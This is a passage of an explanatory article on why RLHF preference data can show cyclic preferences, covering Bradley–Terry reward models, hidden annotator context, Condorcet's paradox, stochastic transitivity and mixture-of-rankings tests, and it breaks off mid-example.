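# Hidden annotator context as an explanation for cyclic preferences in human feedback

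## What are cyclic preferences and hidden context?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of responses, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually gives each response a single number, which assumes that the responses to a prompt can be ranked from worst to best.

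Annotators sometimes pick response A over B more than half the time, B over C more than half the time, and C over A more than half the time. This pattern is a cycle, and assigning one score to each response cannot reproduce it. People's preferences may actually be cyclic, or each annotator may have a consistent ranking and the cycle may appear only because the data combine answers from annotators who rank differently, without recording who gave which answer. Researchers call the missing information hidden context.

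### From comparisons to scores

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks which is better, usually on a scale with several steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and scales with an even number of steps, which force a choice. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

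Annotators' judgments can be heavily processed before they become final labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgments from more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five independent judgments per pair on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three judgments that agreed best, dropped the pair if even those three disagreed by more than two points, and otherwise took the rounded average. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the disagreement that would help tell the two explanations of a cycle apart.

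Most preference datasets are poorly suited to finding cycles directly. Finding a cycle requires three responses to the same prompt, and the HelpSteer3 annotators compared two. It also requires preference rates, such as "60 percent prefer A", and therefore several judgments per pair. The MultiPref dataset has four judgments for each of its 10,461 comparisons, from a pool of 227 annotators, but *ResponseRank* (2025) kept only one of the four, chosen at random, when it used the dataset to imitate ordinary RLHF data. With one judgment per pair, the reward model infers preference rates from similar prompts and responses, because nobody has measured them.

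The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and a response. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, and equal scores give 50 percent. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for a label favouring B. Training on a label favouring B reduces its loss by moving the two scores closer together, and enough such labels will raise B's score above A's.

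Three lines show why such scores cannot yield a cycle:

- P(A beats B) > 1/2 requires r(A) > r(B).
- P(B beats C) > 1/2 requires r(B) > r(C).
- P(C beats A) > 1/2 requires r(C) > r(A).

The first two lines give r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. The same contradiction arises under any rule, logistic or not, in which the response with the higher score wins more than half the time. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that multi-dimensional reward systems, which score each response on several dimensions, don't avoid the problem if the developer then adds up those scores with fixed weights.

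### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Two standard conditions describe how orderly a table of win rates is. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least 50 percent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beat C at least as often as the larger of the other two rates, here 70 percent. The Bradley–Terry model is stricter than both because the first two rates determine the third. The odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), so A must beat C about 78 percent of the time.

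Ignoring exact ties, majority preferences violate the weak condition if and only if they contain a cycle. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, gives an example in which A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent of the time, and A beats C only 40 percent of the time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, state that the weak condition is both necessary and sufficient for there to be scores that match the order of the majority choices. Researchers usually test the condition by assuming that it holds and looking for evidence against it. Toyoda points out that passing such a test is not positive evidence of an order, since there may have been too few comparisons to detect a violation.

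The strong condition reflects an intuition about distance. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that if responses lie along a line and only their positions matter, then A and C are further apart than either is from B, so the comparison between A and C should be the most lopsided of the three. In other words, a better response should do at least as well as a worse one when each is compared with any third response.

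Data can fail the strong condition without containing a cycle. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) includes the choices of 303 Viennese students among universities for a semester abroad. With undecided answers left out, St. Gallen beat Barcelona 144 to 134 (52 percent), Barcelona beat Stockholm 172 to 90 (66 percent), and St. Gallen beat Stockholm 155 to 98 (61 percent). These majorities rank St. Gallen first, Barcelona second and Stockholm third, but strong transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 66 percent. Chance could account for such a small shortfall, so this is weak evidence about the students. The pattern still matters because a poor Bradley–Terry fit is easily mistaken for a cycle. With a misfit of this kind, the majority choices still form an order, although fitted scores need not reproduce it. When Cattelan fitted scores to all six universities in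 the study, Barcelona came out marginally ahead of St. Gallen (0.333 against 0.325), even though St. Gallen had won their direct comparison.

### A formal definition of hidden context

The definition comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Let u(a, z) be the utility of response a in context z, where z covers everything that affects the judgment and that the reward model does not receive as input. Let z follow some probability distribution D. For any fixed z the utilities are ordinary numbers, so the judgments made in that context are consistent. The preference rate in the data is an average over contexts:

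P(a beats b) = the average, over z drawn from D, of a quantity that is 1 if u(a, z) > u(b, z), 0 if u(a, z) < u(b, z), and 1/2 if they are equal.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 percent of users come from high-income families and would rather read something else, while the other 20 percent want the information. Each user is certain and consistent in their preference. The grant response wins 20 percent of the time, and Bradley–Terry fits that rate exactly by giving it a score 1.39 lower than the other response's. A single wavering annotator who picked the grant response one time in five would have produced the same rate. Bradley–Terry was built to describe that kind of wavering, and the rate alone is not enough to distinguish it from a split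 between two groups.

The definition uses the same D for every pair of responses. That condition fails if different people judge different pairs, or if an annotator's criterion depends on which pair they are comparing. Many more patterns of preference then become possible.

Four kinds of hidden context come up repeatedly. The most obvious is the annotator, in which case z stands for the person who judged. The second is the criterion they judged by. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators labelled some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. If a developer merges the two sets without recording which comparisons came from which, the criterion becomes a hidden variable.

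Hidden context can also include an annotator's working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material or a heavy workload may shift what an annotator rewards. They give a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not shown that the shift happens. They also report that the datasets contain prompts, responses and labels, but only sometimes include annotator identities and hardly ever record time on task or what material the annotator saw earlier.

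The fourth kind is momentary error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response 68 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, people who pick the response they like better four times out of five would be about that consistent. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a large part of the disagreement in preference data could come from people disagreeing with themselves rather than with each other. However, the simplest kind of error cannot produce a cycle in the underlying choice rates. If each response's utility receives an independent random shock from the same bell curve, the result is the Thurstone model, an older relative of Bradley–Terry that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. A small sample may still show a cycle by chance.

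Pooling can also stop Bradley–Terry from fitting the data when every annotator follows it exactly, because an average of logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Suppose one group of annotators scores A, B and C at 3, 0 and 0, and another group of equal size scores them at 0, 0 and −3. In the pooled data, A beats B and B beats C 73 percent of the time each, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 88 percent of the time. The true figure is 95 percent. The pooled preferences have no cycle and even satisfy strong transitivity, but no single set of scores matches all three rates. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) constructs its synthetic data similarly, with annotator types that each follow a logistic model and an average that does not.

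### Two readings of a cycle

A single person can have cyclic preferences. Suppose an annotator picks the more accurate of two responses unless one is much longer, in which case she picks the shorter one. Response A is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than B, and B is slightly more accurate and slightly longer than C. She picks A over B and B over C, but A is much longer than C, so she picks C over A. Cattelan gives this general mechanism, in which different aspects decide different comparisons, as a reason to expect systematic cycles in some data. Knowing who judged would not remove this cycle, because the same person made all three choices by the same rule.

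On the other reading, no individual has cyclic preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a case of three people, each with a consistent ranking, whose pooled choices form a cycle. The same reasoning may apply to a single language model if, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes, it answers as if from several rankings in turn. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), instead lists cycles and differences between annotators as separate violations of Bradley–Terry. It explains cycles as the result of different attributes deciding different comparisons, as in the example of accuracy and length.

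Which reading is correct affects what a developer should train. If individuals have cyclic preferences, a scalar reward can't represent any one of them, even if the data is separated by annotator. Pairwise models are the natural remedy in this case, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites cyclic preferences among its main reasons for moving beyond scalar rewards. If the cycle comes from pooling annotators, a pairwise model can reproduce the pooled rates perfectly and still describe no actual user. For example, a 67 percent preference for A over B may come from two people who always choose A and one who never does, in which case a separate scalar reward for each person would be correct.

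*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* instead concludes from its three-person case that Bradley–Terry wastes data, because the model would be valid only for one person's labels at a time. That is true if the developer wants one reward function for everybody, but a model that accounts for who gave each label can use all of them.

Pairwise models also have computational and statistical drawbacks. Ranking ten responses takes ten scores from a scalar model but 45 comparisons from an ordinary pairwise one, although Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this extra computation by computing one vector per response. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes the statistical drawback in a toy case where a true scalar reward exists. The scalar estimator combines evidence from every comparison that involves a given response, while an unrestricted pairwise estimator learns each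 pair from that pair's labels alone. The pairwise estimator therefore has a looser guaranteed limit on its errors, and a language model in training can exploit such errors. The result concerns worst-case bounds in a simple setting, so the size of the penalty in practice remains an open question.

Five kinds of model are candidates for data with an apparent cycle:

- A scalar reward model gives each response one number and, trained on pooled labels, ranks responses roughly by their average win rate (the Borda count).
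- A pairwise preference model takes two responses together and outputs the probability that the first wins, with no score per response required.
- A distributional reward model, the proposal of Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each response a probability distribution over reward values, so that a wide spread can flag responses on which hidden context matters.
- A latent-type model infers unobserved groups of annotators who share a reward function, as in *MiCRo* (2025), which treats the data as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models.
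- A personalised reward model also takes in information about the individual whose judgment it predicts, and in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) that information is a handful of the person's own earlier comparisons.

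## How can consistent annotators produce a cycle together?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that majority votes can go round in a circle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The smallest case has three voters and three options. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, restate it for preference data, with three raters who each give three responses fixed scores:

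| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Rater 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and raters 1 and 2 prefer C to A. A different rater disagrees with the other two on each pair. If a random rater judges each comparison and nobody records which rater it was, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

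All three responses have an average score of 5, so a developer who collected scores instead of comparisons would see a three-way tie. But that tie depends on how each rater uses the scale. Multiplying rater 3's scores by ten would put A well ahead on average without changing any rater's choices.

The cycle is weaker if different people score the two responses. Suppose a developer takes A's score from one randomly chosen rater and B's from another, and the higher score wins. A then beats B in five of the nine combinations, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. Munos and colleagues also present this version, using three policies that each draw at random from three of the nine numbers.

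The three groups of annotators need not be equal in size. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half the population.

That 2025 paper treats equal thirds as a special case of this condition. The condition holds because exactly one type disagrees with the result of each comparison, so the winner's rate is 100 percent minus that type's share. If raters 1, 2 and 3 represent 45, 40 and 15 percent of annotators, B beats C 55 percent of the time, A beats B 60 percent and C beats A 85 percent. The three rates always add up to 200 percent, so the lowest cannot exceed two-thirds, a limit that the next section extends to every mixture of rankings. If one type passes 50 percent, its ranking wins every comparison and the cycle disappears.

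A real population would probably contain all six possible rankings of three responses. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give the exact condition for a cycle in this case. For each of the three links in a cycle, they add up the shares of the rankings that agree with it. A cycle exists if all three sums are above one half or all three are below it. When they drew the six shares at random, with every mix equally likely, about 6 percent of mixes met the condition.

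Different populations can produce the same cycle. In another example from Munos and colleagues, each of three equally large types has a firm preference on one pair and is split evenly on the other two. The pooled rate is again two-thirds for each preference in the cycle, although no type holds any of the rankings in the table above.

### How few groups are enough?

Two groups with fixed rankings can't produce a cycle. If one group is larger, it wins every comparison on which they disagree, so the majority order is that group's ranking. If the groups are equal in size, they tie wherever they disagree, so the only majorities are on pairs where they agree. Those majorities can't form a cycle because they all follow the same ranking.

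Annotators who waver are a different matter. Suppose each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities u in one group and v in the other. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the pooled preference rate for such a population as the average of the groups' logistic curves. For two groups of equal size this is

P(i beats j) = ½σ(u_i − u_j) + ½σ(v_i − v_j).

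The rate exceeds one half when σ(u_i − u_j) > 1 − σ(v_i − v_j). Because 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), the right-hand side equals σ(v_j − v_i). The function σ is increasing, so the condition becomes u_i − u_j > v_j − v_i, or

u_i + v_i > u_j + v_j.

The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher sum of the two utilities. Since each response has a single sum, a cycle is impossible. The proof works for any increasing curve with the same symmetry, including Thurstone's.

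This preserves only weak stochastic transitivity. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group has utilities of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and an equal-sized group has 3, 9 and 4. The sums are 9, 10 and 8, so the majority order is second, first, third. The second response beats the first 50.2 percent of the time, and the first beats the third 57.5 percent of the time. Strong transitivity would require the second to beat the third at least 57.5 percent of the time, but it does so only 52.0 percent of the time.

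Two groups of unequal size can produce a cycle. Suppose response 1 has full citations, response 2 has a few and response 3 has none. Sixty percent of annotators mildly prefer a cleaner answer, and their utilities for the three responses are 0, 1 and 2. The other 40 percent care a lot about sources, and their utilities are 6, 3 and 0.

| Comparison | Rate in the 60% group | Rate in the 40% group | Pooled rate |
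|---|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 26.9% | 95.3% | 54.2% |
| 2 beats 3 | 26.9% | 95.3% | 54.2% |
| 3 beats 1 | 88.1% | 0.2% | 52.9% |

The cycle arises because strength of preference counts for a lot in close comparisons and very little in lopsided ones. Between neighbouring responses, the smaller group is nearly unanimous while the larger group is split 73 to 27, so the smaller group prevails. Between responses 1 and 3, the utility gaps are twice as large in both groups. The larger group's agreement rises from 73 to 88 percent, but the smaller group was already at 95 percent and has almost no room to rise, so the larger group prevails because it has more annotators.

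The cycle exists only when the utilities in the example are multiplied by a factor between about 0.78 and 1.57. Halving them all makes the logistic curves close to straight lines over the relevant range, and the majority order becomes 1, 2, 3, the smaller group's ranking. Doubling them makes both groups decisive on every pair, and the order becomes 3, 2, 1, the larger group's ranking. The cycle would also be hard to detect, because distinguishing a rate of 52.9 percent from 50 percent takes roughly 1,100 judgments of the same pair, and public preference datasets have a handful.

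The average utilities here are 2.4, 1.8 and 1.2, so they contain no cycle and put full citations first. Anonymous comparisons don't reveal these averages, as Shirali and colleagues prove with an extreme form of saturation. Their proof takes any population, makes everyone's preferences 100 times as strong, and adds enough indifferent people that only one annotator in 100 has any preference at all. The average utilities stay the same, but every preference rate must now be within half a percentage point of 50 percent.

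Saturation also produces a cycle among the three raters at the start of this section if their choices are noisy. Suppose each follows a Bradley–Terry model with the scores in the table as utilities. On every pair, two raters favour one response by 1 point and the third favours the other by 2. These differences sum to zero, but the two mild preferences together count for slightly more than the strong one, so each response in the cycle beats the next 52.7 percent of the time. As the raters become more decisive, this rate rises towards two-thirds.

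### Criteria as voters

The voters in Condorcet's paradox can also be criteria within one person's mind. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested this on 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners described by their intelligence, beauty and wealth. The partners ranked as follows:

- Intelligence: x, y, z
- Beauty: y, z, x
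- Wealth: z, x, y

These are the three rankings of Condorcet's paradox. The students saw each pair of partners on a different occasion and could not answer that they were indifferent. Seventeen of the 62 students (27 percent) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May attributed this cycle to their choosing whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

The count fits another explanation equally well. Suppose a student judged each pair on a single criterion, picked at random each time. Each link in the cycle would then occur with probability 2/3, and all three with probability 8/27, which predicts about 18 students out of 62. Such a student has a consistent ranking at every moment but changes rankings between questions, so the criterion is hidden context, whereas a student who counts criteria, as May proposed, has cyclic preferences.

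Repeated choices can separate the two explanations, because a student who counts criteria would repeat the same cycle almost every time. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) model such a chooser statistically in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. Each option has a score on three attributes, each comparison adds fresh noise to each score, and the option that is ahead on at least two attributes wins. They give three options the scores (a, 3a, −a), (−a, a, 3a) and (3a, −a, a), so each option leads the next by 2a on two attributes and trails by 4a on the other. With logistic noise, each option beats the next about 78 percent of the time when a is 1 and 96 percent when a is 2. Makhijani and Ugander prove that these rates can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent for cycles of any length. If a person instead picks one criterion at random for each question, the three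 rates can't all be above two-thirds.

May's students answered each question only once, so his data can't settle the matter. Critics also pointed out that some students may have been forced to choose between options they were indifferent to. In a later experiment, reported in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners.

In that experiment, four models that assume transitivity explained the choices better overall than four models that allow cycles.

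### When pooling cannot create a cycle

Disagreement among annotators doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked. Even if the annotators disagree completely about the best length, their pooled choices won't form a cycle.

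To see why, take a short, a medium and a long response. Nobody ranks the medium one last, because anyone who finds it too long likes the long one even less, and anyone who finds it too short likes the short one even less. In a cycle, the medium response must lose to one of the others. Suppose a majority prefers the short one to it. Everyone in that majority must rank the long response last, so the same majority prefers both short and medium to long. The order is then short, medium, long, which is not a cycle. The same argument applies if the medium response loses to the long one. It also extends to any number of responses, because Liu and colleagues show that, barring ties, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

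The three raters at the start of this section don't fit this pattern. Each response is some rater's last choice, so whichever response is in the middle of the line, one rater ranks it below the other two.

Single-peakedness rules out cycles only when annotators have fixed rankings. In the citation example, one group's utility rises steadily as citations are removed and the other's falls steadily, so both groups are single-peaked, but their pooled choices still form a cycle. This happens because Bradley–Terry annotators choose probabilistically, as if drawing a new ranking for each judgment, and some of those rankings put the middle response last.

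The protection also fails when people disagree about more than one thing. Suppose responses differ in length and in technical detail, each on a scale from 0 to 4, and each annotator prefers the response closest to an ideal combination. Response A is at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (2, 4). The table gives squared distances from three annotators' ideals:

| Ideal (length, detail) | To A | To B | To C | Ranking |
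|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 9 | 17 | A, B, C |
| (4, 1) | 17 | 1 | 13 | B, C, A |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 18 | 2 | C, A, B |

Each of these annotators is as consistent as the ones who cared only about length, but together they hold Condorcet's three rankings. With one dimension, one of the three responses always lies between the other two, and no annotator ranks it last. With two dimensions, the responses can form a triangle, so none lies between the others and each can be some annotator's last choice.

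Suppose annotators with ideal points vote on every possible combination of length and detail, and no combination beats all the others. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a chain of majority votes then leads from any combination to any other, including from a popular one to one that almost everybody dislikes.

Cycles among a few responses can still be rare. If the annotators' ideals are scattered symmetrically around a centre, the majority in a large population prefers whichever response is closer to that centre, so its preferences follow distance and don't form a cycle. In one distance-based model that matches real ranked ballots well, the chance of a cycle among three candidates is 5 percent with 100 voters, 0.5 percent with 1,000 and 0.06 percent with 10,000. Cycles persist in large populations only if the ideals are distributed asymmetrically, as with the three separate camps in the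 table.

### How likely are cycles?

The usual benchmark is the probability of a cycle when each annotator draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three annotators and three responses, a cycle occurs only if the second and third annotators hold the two remaining rankings of the same cycle as the first annotator's, in either order. That is 2 of 36 possibilities, or 5.6 percent. The probability rises to 8.7 percent with 101 annotators and approaches 8.8 percent as the number grows.

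Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. In simulations where 25 annotators ranked responses uniformly at random, the chance that no response beat all the others was 8 percent with three responses, 24 percent with five and 48 percent with ten. Social choice theorists treat such rankings as a worst case because real people agree about many things. Measured rates of cycles in elections are mostly much lower than in these simulations.

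Liu and colleagues prove a result about large numbers of responses. With n responses and at least three labelers who draw their rankings uniformly at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

With three labelers, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. If we divide n responses into separate groups of three, each group independently has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle. The chance that no group contains one is (17/18)^(n/3), or about 15 percent for 99 responses. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether is even lower, because responses from different groups can also form cycles.

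Their second theorem drops the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. It uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The exponential bound still holds if all weights stay between two fixed positive limits, although the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers. The theorem also assumes that every labeler has a strict ranking and draws it independently from the same distribution. It doesn't cover cases where some responses are so much worse than the rest that their weights approach zero as more responses are added.

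The theorem covers a cycle anywhere among the n responses, even among responses no developer would want. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them. They show that an overall winner also becomes unlikely as n grows, but its probability falls much more slowly than the probability of having no cycle. With three labelers, the probability of an overall winner falls roughly as 1/√n.

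Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences, which is a stronger claim than their assumptions support. Their theorem concerns majorities within a panel of fixed size. Under the Luce model, a labeler ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward r = log λ. The population the labelers come from therefore has no cycle, and a single scalar reward matches every preference rate in it exactly.

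For example, if A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, then in the population A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 67 percent and A beats C 75 percent. One in 30 panels of three labelers will still show a majority cycle by chance. Larger panels would make such cycles disappear. If the population instead consists of Condorcet's three equal groups, the cycle will remain, and larger panels will only bring the measured rates closer to two-thirds.

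## Which cycles can hidden context explain, and which can it not?

A ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle. The ranking A, B, C agrees with "A beats B" and "B beats C" but not with "C beats A", and a ranking that agreed with all three would have to place A above itself. Suppose every judgment follows from some annotator's ranking, and every pair goes to the same mix of annotators. The three preference rates then add up to the average number of links that a ranking agrees with. This gives the triangle inequality:

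P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

Because the three preference rates can add up to at most 200 percent, the lowest rate in the cycle is at most 66.7 percent. With Condorcet's three equal groups of annotators, all three rates reach this limit. If A beats B 90 percent of the time, the other two rates can add up to at most 110 percent. Each must exceed 50 percent to form a cycle, so both must be below 60 percent.

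Longer cycles can be stronger. No ranking can agree with all n links of a cycle of n responses, so the rates at which annotators agree with each link add up to at most n − 1, and the lowest rate is at most (n − 1)/n. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, showed that populations can reach this limit. For example, suppose there are n equal groups of annotators, where the first ranks the responses from 1 to n and each later group moves the previous group's top response to the bottom. Exactly one group then disagrees with each link. With ten responses, each can beat the next 90 percent of the time even though every annotator is consistent. The limit is lower if the utilities of different responses vary independently of each other, as some distributional reward models assume.

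Bradley–Terry annotators have scores and noise instead of fixed rankings, but the same limit applies to them. The Luce model gives the same pairwise rates as Bradley–Terry, so we can treat each annotator as drawing a new ranking for every question, and a pool of such annotators as a larger mixture of rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) credits Block and Marschak with a more general theorem that covers other kinds of noise. Under this theorem, a table of pairwise rates comes from a mixture of rankings if and only if it comes from randomly varying utilities that never tie. In the earlier example about citations, the three rates add up to 161 percent, which is within the limit.

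### More than three responses

With three responses, the inequality is also sufficient. If the rates around the cycle add up to between 1 and 2, some mixture of rankings produces them. The lower limit is the same inequality applied to the reversed cycle. For example, a cycle with 60 percent on every link arises if 80 percent of annotators are split evenly among Condorcet's three rankings and the other 20 percent evenly among the reverses of those rankings.

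For four or five responses, checking the triangle inequality on every set of three is enough to tell whether a mixture of rankings can produce the observed preference rates, but for six it isn't. Suppose a writer has three drafts and a revision of each. Each revision beats its own draft half the time and always beats the other two drafts, and all remaining comparisons are even. Every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality, but no mixture of rankings produces these preference rates.

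Each ranking can place at most one draft above its own revision. Suppose a ranking placed draft 1 above revision 1 and draft 2 above revision 2. Since revision 1 always beats draft 2 and revision 2 always beats draft 1, the ranking would have to run draft 1, revision 1, draft 2, revision 2, draft 1, which is impossible. The rates at which the three drafts beat their own revisions can therefore add up to at most 100 percent, but here they add up to 150 percent.

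We can state the general problem geometrically by writing each ranking as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per pair of responses. Mixtures of rankings produce averages of these lists, and the averages fill a solid with flat faces, called the linear ordering polytope. Each face corresponds to an inequality that every mixture obeys. Five responses give 20 triangle inequalities. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, the total number of inequalities is 910 for six responses, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

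*A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem* (Gilboa, 1990) gives a further family of inequalities and a counterexample showing that even these aren't enough. The general problem was still unsolved in July 2025, when *The stochastic 2-binary choice problem* (2025) solved it for populations with at most two rankings. In practice, a computer can still check small cases directly. Six responses have only 720 rankings, so it can search for shares of those rankings that reproduce a given table.

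### The two advisers

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates the inequality with a story about two academic advisers. Jim, a doctoral student, repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times. Jim starts to doubt her rationality and considers switching to Bob's adviser, who picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent, and A over C 70 percent.

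Jim's adviser explains that she always picks the place closest to where she is teaching. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, on Wednesdays next to the library and on Fridays across the street from the coffee shop. Ranked by distance, the places are A, B, C on Monday, B, C, A on Wednesday and C, A, B on Friday. These are Condorcet's three rankings, and the weekday is the hidden context.

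Bob's adviser can't be choosing this way. If he prefers A to B 90 percent of the time and B to C 90 percent of the time, he must hold both preferences at least 80 percent of the time, and whenever he does, he also prefers A to C. But he picks A over C only 70 percent of the time. His rates for A over B, B over C and C over A are 90, 90 and 30 percent, which add up to 210 percent.

Satisfying weak stochastic transitivity therefore doesn't guarantee passing the mixture test, or vice versa. Bob's adviser satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce his choices. A mixture of rankings completely explains the choices of Jim's adviser, even though they violate weak stochastic transitivity. This is why Regenwetter and colleagues reject the common practice of treating such a violation as proof that a person's preferences are intransitive.

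The table below shows how common each combination would be if we drew three rates at random, with all values from 0 to 100 percent equally likely:

| | Some mixture of rankings fits | No mixture of rankings fits |
|---|---|---|
| No cycle | 62.5% | 12.5% (Bob's adviser) |
| Cycle | 4.2% (Jim's adviser) | 20.8% |

With three responses, two-thirds of random tables pass the mixture test and three-quarters have no cycle, so the mixture test is stricter. The relative difference grows with the number of responses. With five, about 12 percent of random tables have no cycle, and *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* reports that only 5 percent fit a mixture.

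Most cycles in the table are too strong for a mixture of rankings to explain, but rates in real data are often close to 50 percent, and a mixture can explain any three-response cycle whose rates are all below two-thirds. Passing the mixture test is therefore weak evidence of consistency when the rates are nearly even. Song and colleagues found that language models passed the test more often at high temperatures, which spread a model's choice probabilities more evenly. They attribute this to rates moving towards 50 percent, not to more coherent preferences.

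Showing that somebody fails the test takes a lot of data. If Bob had made 30 offers of each pair, as Jim did, the total of 210 percent would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so an excess of 10 points could easily be chance. He would need roughly 100 offers of each pair for that excess to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

### What pooled rates leave open

A cycle within the limit could have come from consistent annotators, but it doesn't show that the annotators were consistent. For example, at least three populations would produce a cycle with 60 percent on every link. The first is the population of six consistent groups described above. In the second, every annotator has the same cyclic preferences and answers against them 40 percent of the time. In the third, 60 percent of annotators firmly hold the cycle and the other 40 percent firmly hold the reverse cycle.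 Anonymous comparisons can't distinguish these populations, however large the sample. The same problem affects every three-response cycle within the limit, because one person with noisy cyclic preferences could always produce the same rates.

Looking at several answers from the same person can help. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws from the mixture again at each choice. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) contrasts their approach with one that examines whole patterns of responses. Three answers about A, B and C can form eight patterns, two of which are cyclic. If Jim asked his adviser about all three pairs on the same day, her answers would never be cyclic, but if he asked about each pair on a separate, randomly chosen day, a third of her patterns would be. Her preference rates would be the same in both cases.

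Separating the two readings of a cycle therefore requires the same annotator to judge all three pairs repeatedly. If each annotator's majority choices form an order and a cycle appears only in the combined data, pooling explains the cycle. If one annotator's rates add up to clearly more than 200 percent, switching between rankings can't explain her choices, provided she switches in the same way for every pair. An annotator may also show a cycle within the 200 percent limit, like Jim's adviser. The answers she gives close together are then the most informative, since she may keep to one standard for a few minutes even if she changes it from day to day.

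Researchers who want to estimate rates often separate the comparisons with unrelated questions, called decoys. Decoys help make the answers independent, as the statistical tests require, but they also give the person time to change standards. When the questions are asked together, however, people may remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent with them.

One study that collected enough repetitions is *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*. Each participant judged all ten pairs of five items 15 times, making 150 choices per category of item. RLHF annotators normally give far fewer judgments per prompt.

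### When different people judge different pairs

The triangle inequality and the formal definition of hidden context from Siththaranjan and colleagues both assume that the mix of contexts is the same for every pair. If the mix differs from pair to pair, the three rates are averages over different sets of rankings, and the limit no longer applies.

For example, suppose response A complies fully with a risky request, B complies in part and C refuses. Annotators who judge helpfulness rank them A, B, C, and annotators who judge harmlessness rank them C, B, A. Let h be the share of a pair's judgments that come from helpfulness annotators. Then

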